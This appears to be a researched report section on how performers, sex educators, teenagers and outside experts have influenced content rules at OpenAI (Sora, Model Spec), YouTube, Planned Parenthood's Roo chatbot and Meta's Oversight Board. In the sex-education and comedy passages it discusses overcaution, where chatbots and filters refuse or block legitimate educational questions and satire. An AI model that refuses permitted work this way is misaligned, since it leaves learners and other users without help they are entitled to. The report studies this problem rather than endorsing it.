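The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*, which summarises a Hollywood Reporter investigation, gives a third version. Talent agencies reportedly compared notes and found that OpenAI had told some of them the rule was opt-in and others that it was opt-out. WME, a large agency, reportedly heard first that its clients would have to opt out, and later that OpenAI would not use their likenesses without permission. If this account is right, an agency may have changed the rule in private before the public saw it. The claims come from unnamed sources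 and OpenAI denies them, so it is hard to be confident either way.

The rule failed soon after launch, when users generated the voice and face of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and other performers. Meanwhile, the talent agencies WME, Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency had told OpenAI that none of their clients would take part.

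Copyrighted characters started under a weaker rule. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company treated likeness and copyright "distinctly", Music Business Worldwide reported. Copyright owners had to opt out, but could not do so for all their work at once. They had to flag particular videos or ask OpenAI to block particular characters, according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). An agency executive complained that the opt-out form worked more like a way to report violations and that the process was slow.

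Users quickly made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking drugs and of other famous characters behaving badly. Warner Bros. Discovery said that copyright law had never required owners to opt out, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, demanded immediate action.

OpenAI conceded within days. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised copyright holders more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the option to prohibit their use entirely. He also planned to share some revenue with owners who permitted their use. Field (2025), in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, described the announcement as a reversal of the opt-out policy. Altman credited feedback from users, copyright holders and other groups.

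The agreement over performers came on 20 October, less than three weeks after the launch. In a joint statement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI said it regretted the videos of Cranston and had strengthened its safeguards against copying people who had not opted in. It also committed to responding quickly to complaints. Cranston, United Talent Agency, CAA and the Association of Talent Agents joined the statement.

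The joint statement says that opt-in was OpenAI's policy from the start, and the system card from launch day supports this. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* also described the policy as already in place. Some news reports, however, made it sound like the result of the talks. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025), an NPR report, said the company had released new policies and announced an opt-in policy for artists, performers and other individuals.

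OpenAI adopted a separate rule for dead public figures. After the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. complained about disrespectful videos, the company agreed to take them down. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but let estates ask it not to use a person's likeness. Under this opt-out rule, a family has to find out about the problem and complain. Zelda Williams had been begging people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, Robin Williams.

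| Subject | Position at launch | Position by late October 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people's faces and voices | Opt-in | Opt-in, with stronger safeguards | Enforcement |
| Complaints about likeness | Reporting through the app | A promise to respond quickly | Enforcement |
| Copyrighted characters | Opt-out, one request at a time | Owners to decide whether and how users may generate them; OpenAI says it blocks well-known ones | The rule |
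| Dead public figures | No specific rule in the system card | Estates may ask OpenAI not to use a likeness | The rule, apparently |

Better enforcement was still valuable, because an opt-in rule does little for an actor if it fails. How much enforcement improved is unknown. OpenAI's published launch-day test results cover subjects such as nudity, violence and self-harm, but not how often Sora copied people without their consent. The parties to the October statement gave no figures either.

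In later guidance for Sora, OpenAI kept the rule for living people and added that users could withdraw permission at any time. But on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reported, and the service ended on 26 April. OpenAI said it needed to focus as demand for computing power grew, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, so the closure is weak evidence that performers had won.

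Altman had said that OpenAI would try different approaches in Sora and then apply the results across all its products. The company's general usage policy is narrower than Sora's rule, because it requires consent only where a likeness could confuse people about what is authentic. Performers had won stronger enforcement of Sora's rule, but that gain lost much of its value when Sora closed.

### YouTube's detection tool

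Google's most visible work with performers has been at YouTube, which it owns. In August 2023, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company would work with artists and record labels on AI music. He also suggested that Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploads, could help detect infringement in AI-generated songs (Fortune, 2023). Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group were among YouTube's early partners in this work. But a label may want to license a singer's recordings for AI use while the singer objects to having their voice imitated.

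The work on likeness began with CAA, one of the agencies that later confronted OpenAI. In December 2024, YouTube announced a partnership with the agency to test technology for finding AI-generated videos of its clients. Actors and NBA and NFL athletes would get access first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *YouTube partners with CAA to help celebrities manage digital likeness* (2024). In return, they would help YouTube improve its detection systems and refine the controls, according to YouTube's *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency*.

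The partnership produced a working tool:

1. A person uploads an image of their face.
2. YouTube searches for AI-generated videos that appear to show them.
3. The person reviews the matches and can ask for a video's removal.
4. The request goes through YouTube's existing privacy complaint process.

YouTube's likeness detection tool extended an existing protection rather than giving performers a new right. A YouTube executive told Axios that creators could already ask for the removal of fakes that copied their face or voice, and that the technology let the company offer this protection at scale (*YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*, 2025). The tool addresses a weakness of complaint systems. During the Sora dispute, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, said that owners could not feasibly find every use of their material themselves.

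YouTube first offered its likeness detection tool to famous people, then added star creators such as MrBeast to the test group. In September 2025 it said it would extend access over the following months to everyone in its Partner Program, through which creators earn money on the site. In 2026 it added a pilot group of government officials, journalists and political candidates, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. By then, Tubefilter had run a headline describing likeness detection as "now open to all".

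During the early stages, actors who had neither a YouTube channel nor an agency with famous clients had to find fakes by hand. Performers known mainly for their voices also gained less, because the tool, as YouTube described it in 2025, searched for faces. This gap is odd, since YouTube had begun its AI partnerships with the music industry. Voice actors and backing singers might have pointed it out early on, but the announced test groups consisted of actors, athletes and online stars.

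### Did bargaining power make the difference?

Performers went into the Sora dispute with protections they had won elsewhere. After the 2023 strikes, actors secured rules on consent and payment for studios' use of their likenesses (Fortune, 2025). Screenwriters obtained a rule that AI cannot write or rewrite literary material, which stops studios from using AI output to reduce a writer's credit. In June 2026, SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a new four-year contract, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) lists stronger AI protections among the contract's gains.

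These contracts bind studios and streaming services, but not OpenAI. The union's members could strike against a film studio, but not against OpenAI, because they didn't work there. Performers and agencies could still withhold their cooperation and damage OpenAI's reputation in an industry it wanted to work with. Fortune (2025) reported that CAA and United Talent Agency publicly attacked Sora 2 as they withdrew their clients.

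Performers have also gained some legal protection. California passed legislation in 2024 that requires performers' consent for digital replicas, and many states let estates control a dead person's likeness, in some cases for up to 100 years. The union also wants a national standard. In the October statement, all the parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorised digital replicas, although OpenAI had already supported it. Congress had still not passed the bill in June 2026, and *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) describes an open letter urging it to do so.

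SAG-AFTRA says that in October 2024 it signed a contract with Ethovox, a company building an AI model of the human voice, and that the contract includes the union's own AI safeguards. Performers can enforce a contract like this, so it protects them more firmly than OpenAI's promise to answer complaints quickly.

On the whole, the groups with the most bargaining power did best. The studios were in the strongest position because they owned characters that OpenAI wanted to use, and Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued other AI companies over copyright. Within days, OpenAI promised them it would reverse the rule. Disney later agreed to license its characters for three years and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but The Next Web reports that the deal collapsed when Sora closed and that no money had changed hands. Performers with a union and powerful agencies got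 better enforcement in about three weeks. The comedians, who had no bargaining power, are not known to have changed any rule.

The watermark decision is the best evidence against this explanation, because artists with no contract or union obtained it through ordinary feedback. The decision also suited OpenAI, which gave its paying customers a better product and could still trace videos through the hidden metadata. Consultation seems to work when a company can grant a request without giving up much, and bargaining matters more when the company would lose money, users or a feature it wants to keep.

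Publicity is a rival explanation. The videos of SpongeBob, King and Cranston embarrassed OpenAI in the same few weeks, and the company might have acted to protect its reputation even without threats from unions or studios. But the Sora testers' protest also attracted international coverage and had no known effect on any content rule. This suggests that publicity alone is not enough, although the testers complained mainly about their working conditions, a less alarming story than fake videos of a civil rights leader.

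The effect of legal rights is also hard to separate from that of a union. King's estate had no union, but it could rely on the law in many states and on King's reputation, and it got results within days. The studios also relied on property rights. Legal rights may therefore be more valuable than collective organisation, and a union may mainly help by turning one actor's complaint into a negotiation. Performers less famous than Cranston may have no other way to get a company's attention.

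The groups also asked for different things, so any comparison between them is rough. A company can block SpongeBob with a fairly simple filter. It is harder to build a model that lets a comedian write a cruel joke about racism but refuses to write a racist one, because the two can be difficult to tell apart. The comedians might have struggled to get this even with a powerful union.

A better test would compare people who differ only in bargaining power. After the October agreement, a researcher could have prompted Sora for videos of 50 stars and 50 little-known working actors, none of whom had opted in, and compared how often it blocked the requests. The written rule gave both groups the same protection. If Sora had blocked requests for the stars far more often, the agreement would have helped mainly the people who negotiated it. Sora has closed, but researchers can run the same test on other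 video generators.

Performers are relying on the courts to decide whether AI companies may train models on creative work without permission. In October 2026, SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and both branches of the Writers Guild filed a brief in a copyright case that news organisations and writers brought against OpenAI. Phillips reports in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* that the unions asked the judge to reject the argument that training without permission is "fair use", an exception to copyright. A ruling could affect far more artists than the Sora agreement did, including those who never joined a union.

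Bargaining can harm people who take no part in it. A technology company, a performers' union, talent agencies and the actor Bryan Cranston issued the joint statement. Their rule protected Cranston, but it also stopped comedians from using Sora to mock living politicians who had not agreed to appear. Mirowski and colleagues had found that comedians value satire of the powerful and that AI filters already made it hard to write.

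## Have sex educators had a say in rules on sexual content?

Sex educators have had less visible influence on AI content rules than clinicians or performers. OpenAI showed the American Psychological Association an early draft of its principles for how ChatGPT should treat teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) credits the association but names no sex educators. No known public record shows Anthropic, Google or Meta consulting them on chatbot rules either. Companies do not name everyone they ask, so some educators may have given advice in private. Sex educators have far more control over chatbots run by health organisations, such as Planned Parenthood's Roo.

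### Why sex education is a hard case

Accurate teaching about sex uses many of the words and images that filters screen for. A nurse who explains how to put on a condom has to mention an erect penis, and a useful diagram shows one. A filter that scores words and shapes can easily misclassify the lesson as pornography.

Many learners are also minors. When a 14-year-old asks whether sex hurts the first time, the message combines sex and a child, the combination companies most want to block. They have good reason to be strict, since OpenAI reports that some users have tried to make its models produce material that seems intended to serve sexual fantasies about minors. OpenAI runs classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time to catch such attempts (OpenAI, 2025).

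Even an accurate filter can block many innocent questions. Suppose a million people each send a chatbot a message about sex, and 1,000 of them want abusive material. A filter that catches 99% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 990 abusive requests and 9,990 innocent ones. The company could loosen the filter, but then more abusive requests would get through.

People wrongly blocked by rules on sexual content may have few other places to ask. *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* (2026), a study of Roo, points out that sex education in American schools often leaves out or stigmatises LGBTQ+ people. Many LGBTQ+ teenagers therefore look for answers online.

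### What the published rules allow

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* had separate rules for erotica and for sexual content involving minors. Sexual content involving minors, including fiction, was the only kind of content it banned in every circumstance. The model was not allowed to translate such material, even if the user supplied it. But it could discuss the subject factually and without graphic detail in educational contexts. This exception also covered non-graphic accounts of abuse that someone had suffered.

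The rule on erotica was looser. The model could write it only in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. In one example, a user asks what happens when a penis goes into a vagina. The approved reply explains the biology, and a refusal breaks the rule. The question sounds like one a child might ask, but the approved reply does not start by checking the user's age.

Only OpenAI could change the erotica rule. A charity that built a sex education chatbot on OpenAI's models could not switch the rule off, and would have to rely on the model to recognise the charity's lessons as educational.

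The exceptions left some of the hardest cases open. The rule on minors did not define "non-graphic", and useful condom instructions have to be fairly graphic. If a 15-year-old asks how to make first sex with a boyfriend less painful, a sex educator might talk about consent, lubricant, going slowly and contraception. A cautious model could classify the same answer as sexual content involving a minor. Worked examples would help more than another general principle, and educators could supply them from questions they hear in class.

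OpenAI had already relaxed its approach in February 2025, when it allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts as part of a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). The adult mode that it later shelved would have gone further. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since the October 2025 edition and reorganised it in October 2026. Mowshowitz found the reorganised text broadly similar to the previous version, so the educational exceptions may have survived, but educators should check the current text before relying on them.

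OpenAI's usage policy forbids customers from using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" anyone under 18. A lesson about puberty does none of these things, but a school that teaches with ChatGPT might want explicit assurance of this, since OpenAI can close the accounts of people who break the policy.

In December 2025, OpenAI published principles for how its model should treat users aged 13 to 17. It wants the model to take extra care with subjects including sexualised role-play, explicit content, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's announcement does not mention contraception, consent or sexually transmitted infections. The commitment to avoid talking down to teenagers would support a direct answer to a question about the pill. But the commitment to encourage support from people offline might lead the model to recommend talking to a parent,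 which could be risky for a teenager whose parents would punish them for asking.

The principles can also affect adults, because OpenAI uses the teenage settings when it is unsure of someone's age. A teacher preparing a lesson could therefore get more guarded answers than the rules for adults require. OpenAI revised its teenage guidance again in August 2026, this time to clarify which "relational interactions" were appropriate, according to its release notes.

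Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 banned sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chat. Unlike OpenAI's Model Spec, it did not set out educational exceptions. Read literally, a ban on depicting intercourse could cover an explanation of how conception happens. Anthropic probably relies on Claude's judgement to tell sex education from explicit content, which fits its constitution. But an educator who wants to challenge a refusal has less text to cite than they would under OpenAI's rules.

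### How well do chatbots answer?

Snapchat, an app popular with teenagers, has a chatbot called My AI. For *Large Language Models in an App*, 15 researchers each asked My AI the same questions about sexual consent, refusing sex, sexual assault and sexting. Its replies stressed clear communication about consent and refusal. They were generally consistent across researchers, but varied enough that some young people might understand the subject less well than others.

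My AI advised consulting a caregiver about problems with sexual assault or sexting. This is sensible for many children but dangerous for a child whose caregiver is the abuser. A safer reply would offer a choice of adults, such as a teacher, a doctor or a helpline worker. The study recommends that educators supplement what the chatbot teaches. Because researchers asked the questions, the study could not show how a frightened teenager would respond to the answers.

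Estimates of chatbots' accuracy on sexual health vary widely. *Chatbots and Sexual Health*, a guide from the Canadian sexual-health organisation Action Canada, cites a 2025 study by Latt and colleagues in which ChatGPT was accurate only 64% of the time. The study used real queries from clinical practice, so its figure is more relevant than one based on textbook questions. However, AI models have improved quickly since then, so the figure may be too low for current versions.

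A chatbot that doctors helped to design did much better in its own evaluation. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (2026), a study with an author at the Oxford Internet Institute, describes how a medically led team developed the chatbot for a mobile app and evaluated it in five stages, which included made-up test cases, attempts by clinicians to find its weaknesses, and a controlled release to real users.

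In the stages that clinicians reviewed, fewer than 2% of replies were clinically inaccurate, and none was unsafe at the highest level of severity. In the controlled release, the team reviewed 5,195 real conversations and found clinical inaccuracies in 47 of them, or 0.9%. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate would be between about 0.7% and 1.2%. If a million women each had one conversation, roughly 9,000 of those conversations would contain an inaccuracy.

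The two studies don't show that medical supervision cut the error rate from 36% to 1%, because they used different questions and may have counted errors differently. Women who use a well-being app may also ask simpler questions than patients who contact a clinic. To find out how much the supervision helped, researchers could put the same questions to both chatbots and ask clinicians to judge the replies without knowing which chatbot produced them.

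Error rates also don't count refusals, so a chatbot that declined every difficult question could have an excellent error rate and still be useless to a teenager. Reliable figures on how often current chatbots refuse questions about sex education are hard to find, but a test would be fairly simple. Educators could write down 200 questions they hear in class, in their pupils' own words, and pair each with a similar question about a non-sexual part of the body. Researchers could then ask both sets from adult and teenage accounts and compare how often the chatbots answered in full.

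### What sexual-health organisations want

Sexual-health organisations' public advice about chatbots is mostly about how to use them safely. In *Asking AI About Sex and Relationships*, Brook, a British charity, accepts that a chatbot can feel less embarrassing than a teacher or a parent. It considers AI useful for definitions, such as what "STI" stands for. It also warns that a chatbot can't judge whether a situation is safe or whether someone has fully consented, and that its answers may leave out LGBTQ+ and minority ethnic young people. Brook wants young people to check what they read and to take anything personal or urgent to a clinic.

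Action Canada similarly recommends asking a chatbot for its sources, checking who wrote them and when, and not sharing health details. It also calls for comprehensive sex education for all students, so that they can better judge a chatbot's answers.

A company could turn much of this into rules. For example, a chatbot could cite a health service, name a confidential local clinic, avoid asking for identifying details, and explain when a question needs an examination. But neither organisation asks AI companies for a specific rule, and neither mentions chatbots that refuse to answer. Both have real expertise, but they recommend their own services as an alternative to AI, so they have some stake in how much people rely on chatbots.

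Privacy may matter more than wording to some users. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. They aimed to recruit equal numbers from states that ban abortion and states that allow it. Most participants accepted the privacy risks because they found the chatbots useful, but they worried more about questions on abortion. The harms participants identified included prosecution, harassment and stigma.

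Kaleva and colleagues recommend moderation rules adapted to sexual and reproductive health, stronger legal protection, and privacy features that companies design with users. A well-written medical exception would not protect users' privacy, because a chatbot could answer a question about abortion pills correctly and still leave a record that puts the person who asked at risk.

### The longer record on social platforms

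Campaigners have had more visible success with social media companies, which have struggled with the same distinction for longer. In January 2022, the Center for Intimacy Justice, an American non-profit, published a survey of 60 businesses working in women's and gender-diverse people's health. All 60 said Facebook had rejected at least one of their advertisements, and half said it had suspended their advertising accounts. The Center wanted Facebook's owner, Meta, to stop treating health products as adult content.

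Meta revised its advertising rules that October. The new text made clear that businesses could advertise sexual and reproductive health products to adults, but still barred advertisements focused on sexual pleasure. The campaign probably helped change the wording, but enforcement changed more slowly, and in 2025 the Center reported that rejections were still widespread. Because the rule covered advertisements to adults, it did little for organisations trying to reach teenagers.

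In January 2021, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on a Brazilian user's Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, which included photographs of uncovered nipples. An automated system had removed the post even though the company's rules allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. The company restored it after the Board took up the case. The Board still overturned the original removal, and asked the company to improve its automated detection and let people appeal to a human reviewer. Meta later changed its systems to send more such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

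In January 2023 the Board overturned the removal of two posts in which a transgender and non-binary couple, raising money for surgery, posed bare-chested with their nipples covered. It also advised Meta to rewrite its nudity rule around clear criteria that did not discriminate by sex or gender. Unlike the ruling, this advice was not binding. In both cases, the Board could consider the rule only after a user's post had been removed.

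The researcher Carolina Are ran policy workshops for users whom platforms had removed, to help them write proposals for better rules. The workshops were closer to co-drafting than an appeal is, but no platform had committed to adopting the proposals, and none is known to have changed a rule because of them.

The breast cancer case is the most relevant to chatbots. The company's rules already had a medical exception, but its software didn't apply it. An AI company could have the same problem if its specification allows sex education but a separate filter blocks the answer.

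### How fifteen teenagers changed Roo

Roo is a free chatbot on the website of Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care. It had about 640,000 sessions in 2023. Roo searches each question for keywords and returns a reply from a library that Planned Parenthood's education and content staff have written to the organisation's medical standards, rather than composing its own answers as ChatGPT does. When it finds no match, it offers other resources, including a live chat with a health educator.

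The educators therefore control every word, and Roo cannot invent medical facts. But it can answer only the questions its staff have anticipated.

In 2023, researchers at Northwestern University wanted to include a chatbot in a trial of an HIV prevention programme for LGBTQ+ teenagers. They decided to adapt Planned Parenthood's chatbot, Roo, instead of building their own. The two sides took about six months to agree the arrangement, and neither paid the other. The researchers then asked the project's youth council to try Roo.

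The council had 15 members aged 15 to 18. Nine were transgender, gender-nonconforming or questioning their gender. Members met on a private server on the messaging platform Discord, where they could use pseudonyms, and received $30 a month in gift cards. The university's ethics board did not require parental permission, because asking could have put some members at risk.

Over one week, the researchers posted three open questions about Roo. Members replied in writing, responded to one another, and used emoji to show agreement. The researchers summarised the discussion, let members check the summary, and passed it to Planned Parenthood. Its staff chose which changes to make based on how often members had raised a point, how many had endorsed it, and how practical it was.

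| What members raised | What Planned Parenthood did |
|---|---|
| No ready-made questions on sexual assault, sex toys or miscarriage | Added answers on all three |
| Very little on transgender health | Added 15 answers, on subjects such as testosterone and chest binding |
| Vague replies such as "everybody is different" | Added statistics and examples |
| Wording that assumed a user's gender | Rewrote prompts and answers |
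| Uncertainty about whether Roo was a person, a script or AI | Explained in the introduction what Roo is and what it can't do |
| Requests for topic menus, a dark mode and a more advanced AI model | Left them for possible later versions |

Responding to some of the feedback required an educator's judgement. One member was tired of hearing "it depends" and wanted statistics, and seven others endorsed the comment. Another member pointed out that a figure for when people usually first have sex could pressure someone to have sex by 17. Planned Parenthood responded by adding numbers with more context.

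The change to gendered wording was less straightforward. Roo had suggested the question "Does it hurt for girls to have sex for the first time?", and Planned Parenthood replaced "girls" with "people with vaginas". But one member had said that Roo should still recognize the original question, because a young girl would probably phrase it that way. The researchers say the new answers remain accessible to such users. Since Roo relies on keywords, Planned Parenthood could check this by asking it the question in both forms.

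The teenagers also disagreed about more advanced AI. One proposed training a version of GPT-4 on reliable sexual-health material so that it could answer the "medium-depth" questions that Roo often couldn't. Another warned that ChatGPT "does literally just lie sometimes". The medically led chatbot for women suggests that a model that writes its own answers can have a low error rate, but its team had to review thousands of conversations to show this.

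*Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* describes the teenagers as co-designers. They proposed changes and one of them drew a new layout, but Planned Parenthood made the decisions, so their power was only advisory. Their influence is unusually easy to trace, because readers can match a complaint about missing information on chest binding to a new answer on the subject. OpenAI has published nothing as specific about how its clinicians changed ChatGPT.

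It is harder to tell how much would have changed anyway, because Planned Parenthood's staff regularly update Roo. Planned Parenthood made the changes between May 2023 and October 2024, and its staff also helped to analyse the feedback, so this was not an independent evaluation. One popular request, for a way to reach a human, arose partly because the researchers had removed live chat from the version the teenagers tested, as it could have affected the results of their trial. The public version of Roo already had this feature.

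The study records changes to Roo but doesn't cover changes in what teenagers learned or did. Fifteen volunteers, some recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, can't represent all LGBTQ+ teenagers. They still found gaps that Planned Parenthood's educators had missed, which suggests that a company should consult learners as well as teachers.

Planned Parenthood could act on the feedback fairly easily because it owned the answers and could add or edit them one at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic can't edit individual replies this way because their models write a new one each time. The companies could still have sex educators and teenagers write test questions and criteria for good answers, as physicians did for OpenAI's HealthBench. The most useful questions would be those where an honest answer to a teenager has to be explicit.

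## How can an outsider tell whether a consultation changed anything?

To judge a consultation, an outsider needs to see the advice, the company's response to it, and the rule before and after the consultation. The study of Planned Parenthood's chatbot Roo contains most of this. AI companies usually publish the rule but say little about the advice. Meta's Oversight Board has a much fuller public record, but it deals with social media posts, not chatbots, and even its figures are easy to misread.

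### The critique of token participation

"Participation-washing" means using people's involvement to make a project look more democratic than it is. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI developers against this practice, which they had seen in urban planning, overseas development and business. For example, when a city requires a public workshop before it approves a building, planners may hold the workshop and ignore what residents say. Sloane and colleagues also think the economics of AI discourage good consultation. Companies want products that spread to new places at little extra cost, but advice from one group may not suit the next, so a company would have to keep paying for new consultations.

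Even a short consultation can catch errors. Within a week, the teenagers who tested Roo found gaps that Planned Parenthood's educators had missed. Sloane and colleagues accept short consultations if organisers design them for a particular setting and document them so others can learn from them. They also want developers to recognise participation as work and offer to pay for it.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, worry more about co-optation, in which a powerful organisation uses other people's participation for its own ends. In one of their examples, more than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries built translation benchmarks for 39 African languages. Companies with more data and computing power could use that work to improve their products without helping the languages' speakers. Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech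 in ten days, avoided this by refusing to share the data with companies. A therapist who writes ideal replies for a chatbot company faces a similar risk, because the company may use them in a product that competes with therapy.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that consultation by a private company can't replace democratic decisions on matters of major public concern. They are right about whether companion chatbots should be legal for children. But no legislature will write a chatbot's reply to a person who hints at suicide. A company will decide that whether or not it consults anyone, and it will probably decide better if it talks to clinicians first.

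The most systematic evidence comes from *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which draws on a review of 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviews with 12 of the people behind them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself. In 74 projects, the project leaders chose most of the participants. Of the 68 projects that gathered people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

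None of the projects let participants rule out AI as a solution, but this result partly reflects how the researchers chose their sample. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed any project whose participants had talked the team out of using AI.

One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant a two-hour session, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues answer that some participation is worse than none, because it can exploit people, strengthen those who already have power, or replace something more meaningful. Whether a short session helps depends largely on what the company does afterwards. A session in which psychiatrists find a dangerous reply has done some good, but it does harm if the company then tells the public that psychiatrists support its product.

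*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling", because companies have little incentive to share control of them and because a model meant for every use gives people nothing concrete to discuss. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring tool in their own classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect above clarity. The paper proposes adding a layer for each field, called a "subfloor", where bodies such as unions or patient groups would own shared data, audits and rules.

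This argument is strongest for documents that cover everything, such as a constitution. It is weaker for taxonomies, because the clinicians who sorted distressed users' messages for OpenAI in 2024 had concrete cases to work from, even though OpenAI's models are general-purpose. Patient groups could help govern a shared medical model, but many patients would still ask ChatGPT.

### Six tests

The critique is more useful when it leads to questions that someone outside the company can try to answer.

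| Question | Good evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision still open? | The company published its options before choosing | OpenAI had reportedly told its Expert Council that it would launch adult mode anyway |
| Could participants see and try the draft? | They used a model that followed it | The 2024 clinicians could do this only in the last three workshops |
| Were they paid and free to speak? | Published terms on pay and confidentiality | Sora's early testers worked unpaid and needed approval to share videos |
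| Did anyone publish the advice? | The recommendations, in the advisers' words | The Roo study summarises what the teenagers asked for |
| Did the company answer it? | A reply to each recommendation, with reasons | Meta replies publicly to the Oversight Board |
| Can a reader trace a change to it? | Matching advice and new text, with dates | Roo gained 15 answers on transgender health |

The first question matters most, because advice given after a decision is closed can rarely do more than embarrass the company. The next two are mainly about the quality of the advice. If a company doesn't pay, it hears from people who can afford to work for nothing. But payment can make advisers reluctant to criticise, so freedom to speak matters even more when they are paid.

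Companies can pass the fourth and fifth tests too easily, with a reply such as "We value this feedback and will consider it." In a useful reply, the company names the recommendation, says whether it accepts or rejects it, and gives a reason that someone could dispute.

A consultation can fail several tests and still improve a rule. OpenAI's clinicians may have prevented many bad replies in 2025, even though the company published none of their individual recommendations. Failing the tests mostly means that outsiders have to take the company's word that the consultation changed anything.

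### Version histories and meeting minutes

OpenAI publishes dated editions of its Model Spec, so anyone can compare two and see which sentences are new. Comparing editions is better than relying on the company's own list of changes. For example, the changelog for its usage policies left out the rewording of the clause on licensed advice.

A version history shows what changed and when, but not why. The October 2025 Model Spec gained text on delusions and mania while OpenAI was consulting clinicians, but the document doesn't show which words, if any, came from them. Comparing the draft the clinicians saw with the final text would separate their edits from what OpenAI had already written.

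Minutes can supply some of the reasons. Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018) describes a meeting that the company, now Meta, held every two weeks to discuss changes to its content rules. Staff first gave a "heads up" presentation to introduce a problem, before they had gathered outside views and data. Later, they presented options and a recommendation for the group to discuss. Facebook promised to publish the minutes of every meeting.

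Minutes have an advantage over a version history if they record the options staff considered, because a reader can then see what the company rejected as well as what it adopted. With a "heads up", a profession could also learn that a decision was coming while there was still time to influence it.

Meta consults people outside the company in private and typically withholds their names, partly because some groups, especially in vulnerable communities, ask for confidentiality. Meta (2024) says it always tells the people it consulted what it decided, and posts a summary of the consultation beside the revised rule. An outsider can read that summary but usually can't ask the people consulted whether it is fair.

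Independent observers could check such claims. *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion* (Kettemann and Schulz, 2020) reports on a pilot study of how Facebook tried to make its rules legitimate through set procedures and outside involvement. Kettemann sat in on meetings of the company's policy team and interviewed experts. Kettemann and Schulz's institute paid for the research, and Facebook reviewed the text for confidential information before publication but requested no removals. No similar study of how an AI company writes its behaviour specification is widely known, though OpenAI let researchers publish accounts of its 2024 workshops.

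A company can also skip its own consultation process. Meta's Safety Advisory Council wrote that the company had not consulted it before ending its fact-checking programme and making other major changes in January 2025, according to MediaPost's *Safety Council To Meta*.

### The Oversight Board's record

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts that Meta funds. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations on wider policy do not. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* describes a procedure in which the company replies publicly to each recommendation within 60 days and then tracks what it does in response. The Board therefore passes the fourth and fifth tests, unlike OpenAI's Expert Council.

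It is harder to say how often Meta follows the advice, because the published figures count different things.

| Who counted | Recommendations | What the figure includes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, report for 2024 | 317 | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does | 74% |
| Meta, to the end of 2025 | 326 | Meta has committed to them or is exploring whether they are feasible | 80% |
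| Calculated from Meta's tracker, replies from January to early June 2026 | 21 | Meta has committed to them in full | 19% |

The first figure comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the second from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Neither is a rate of completed changes, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported that Meta had "implemented" about 75% of the recommendations.

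The share of recommendations Meta accepted in its 21 most recent replies depends on what counts as accepted. Meta accepted four in full and nine in part, was assessing three, said it was already following four, and refused one. Counting the three under assessment as accepted raises the share from 62% to 76%, close to Meta's overall figure. In early June, Meta had not marked any of the 21 as complete.

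Some of these changes take time, but others look easy. In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta's January overhaul, and Meta promised to reply within 60 days, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One recommendation was to remove the word "transgenderism" from Meta's hateful conduct policy. Meta replied that June that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and the tracker still showed that answer almost a year later.

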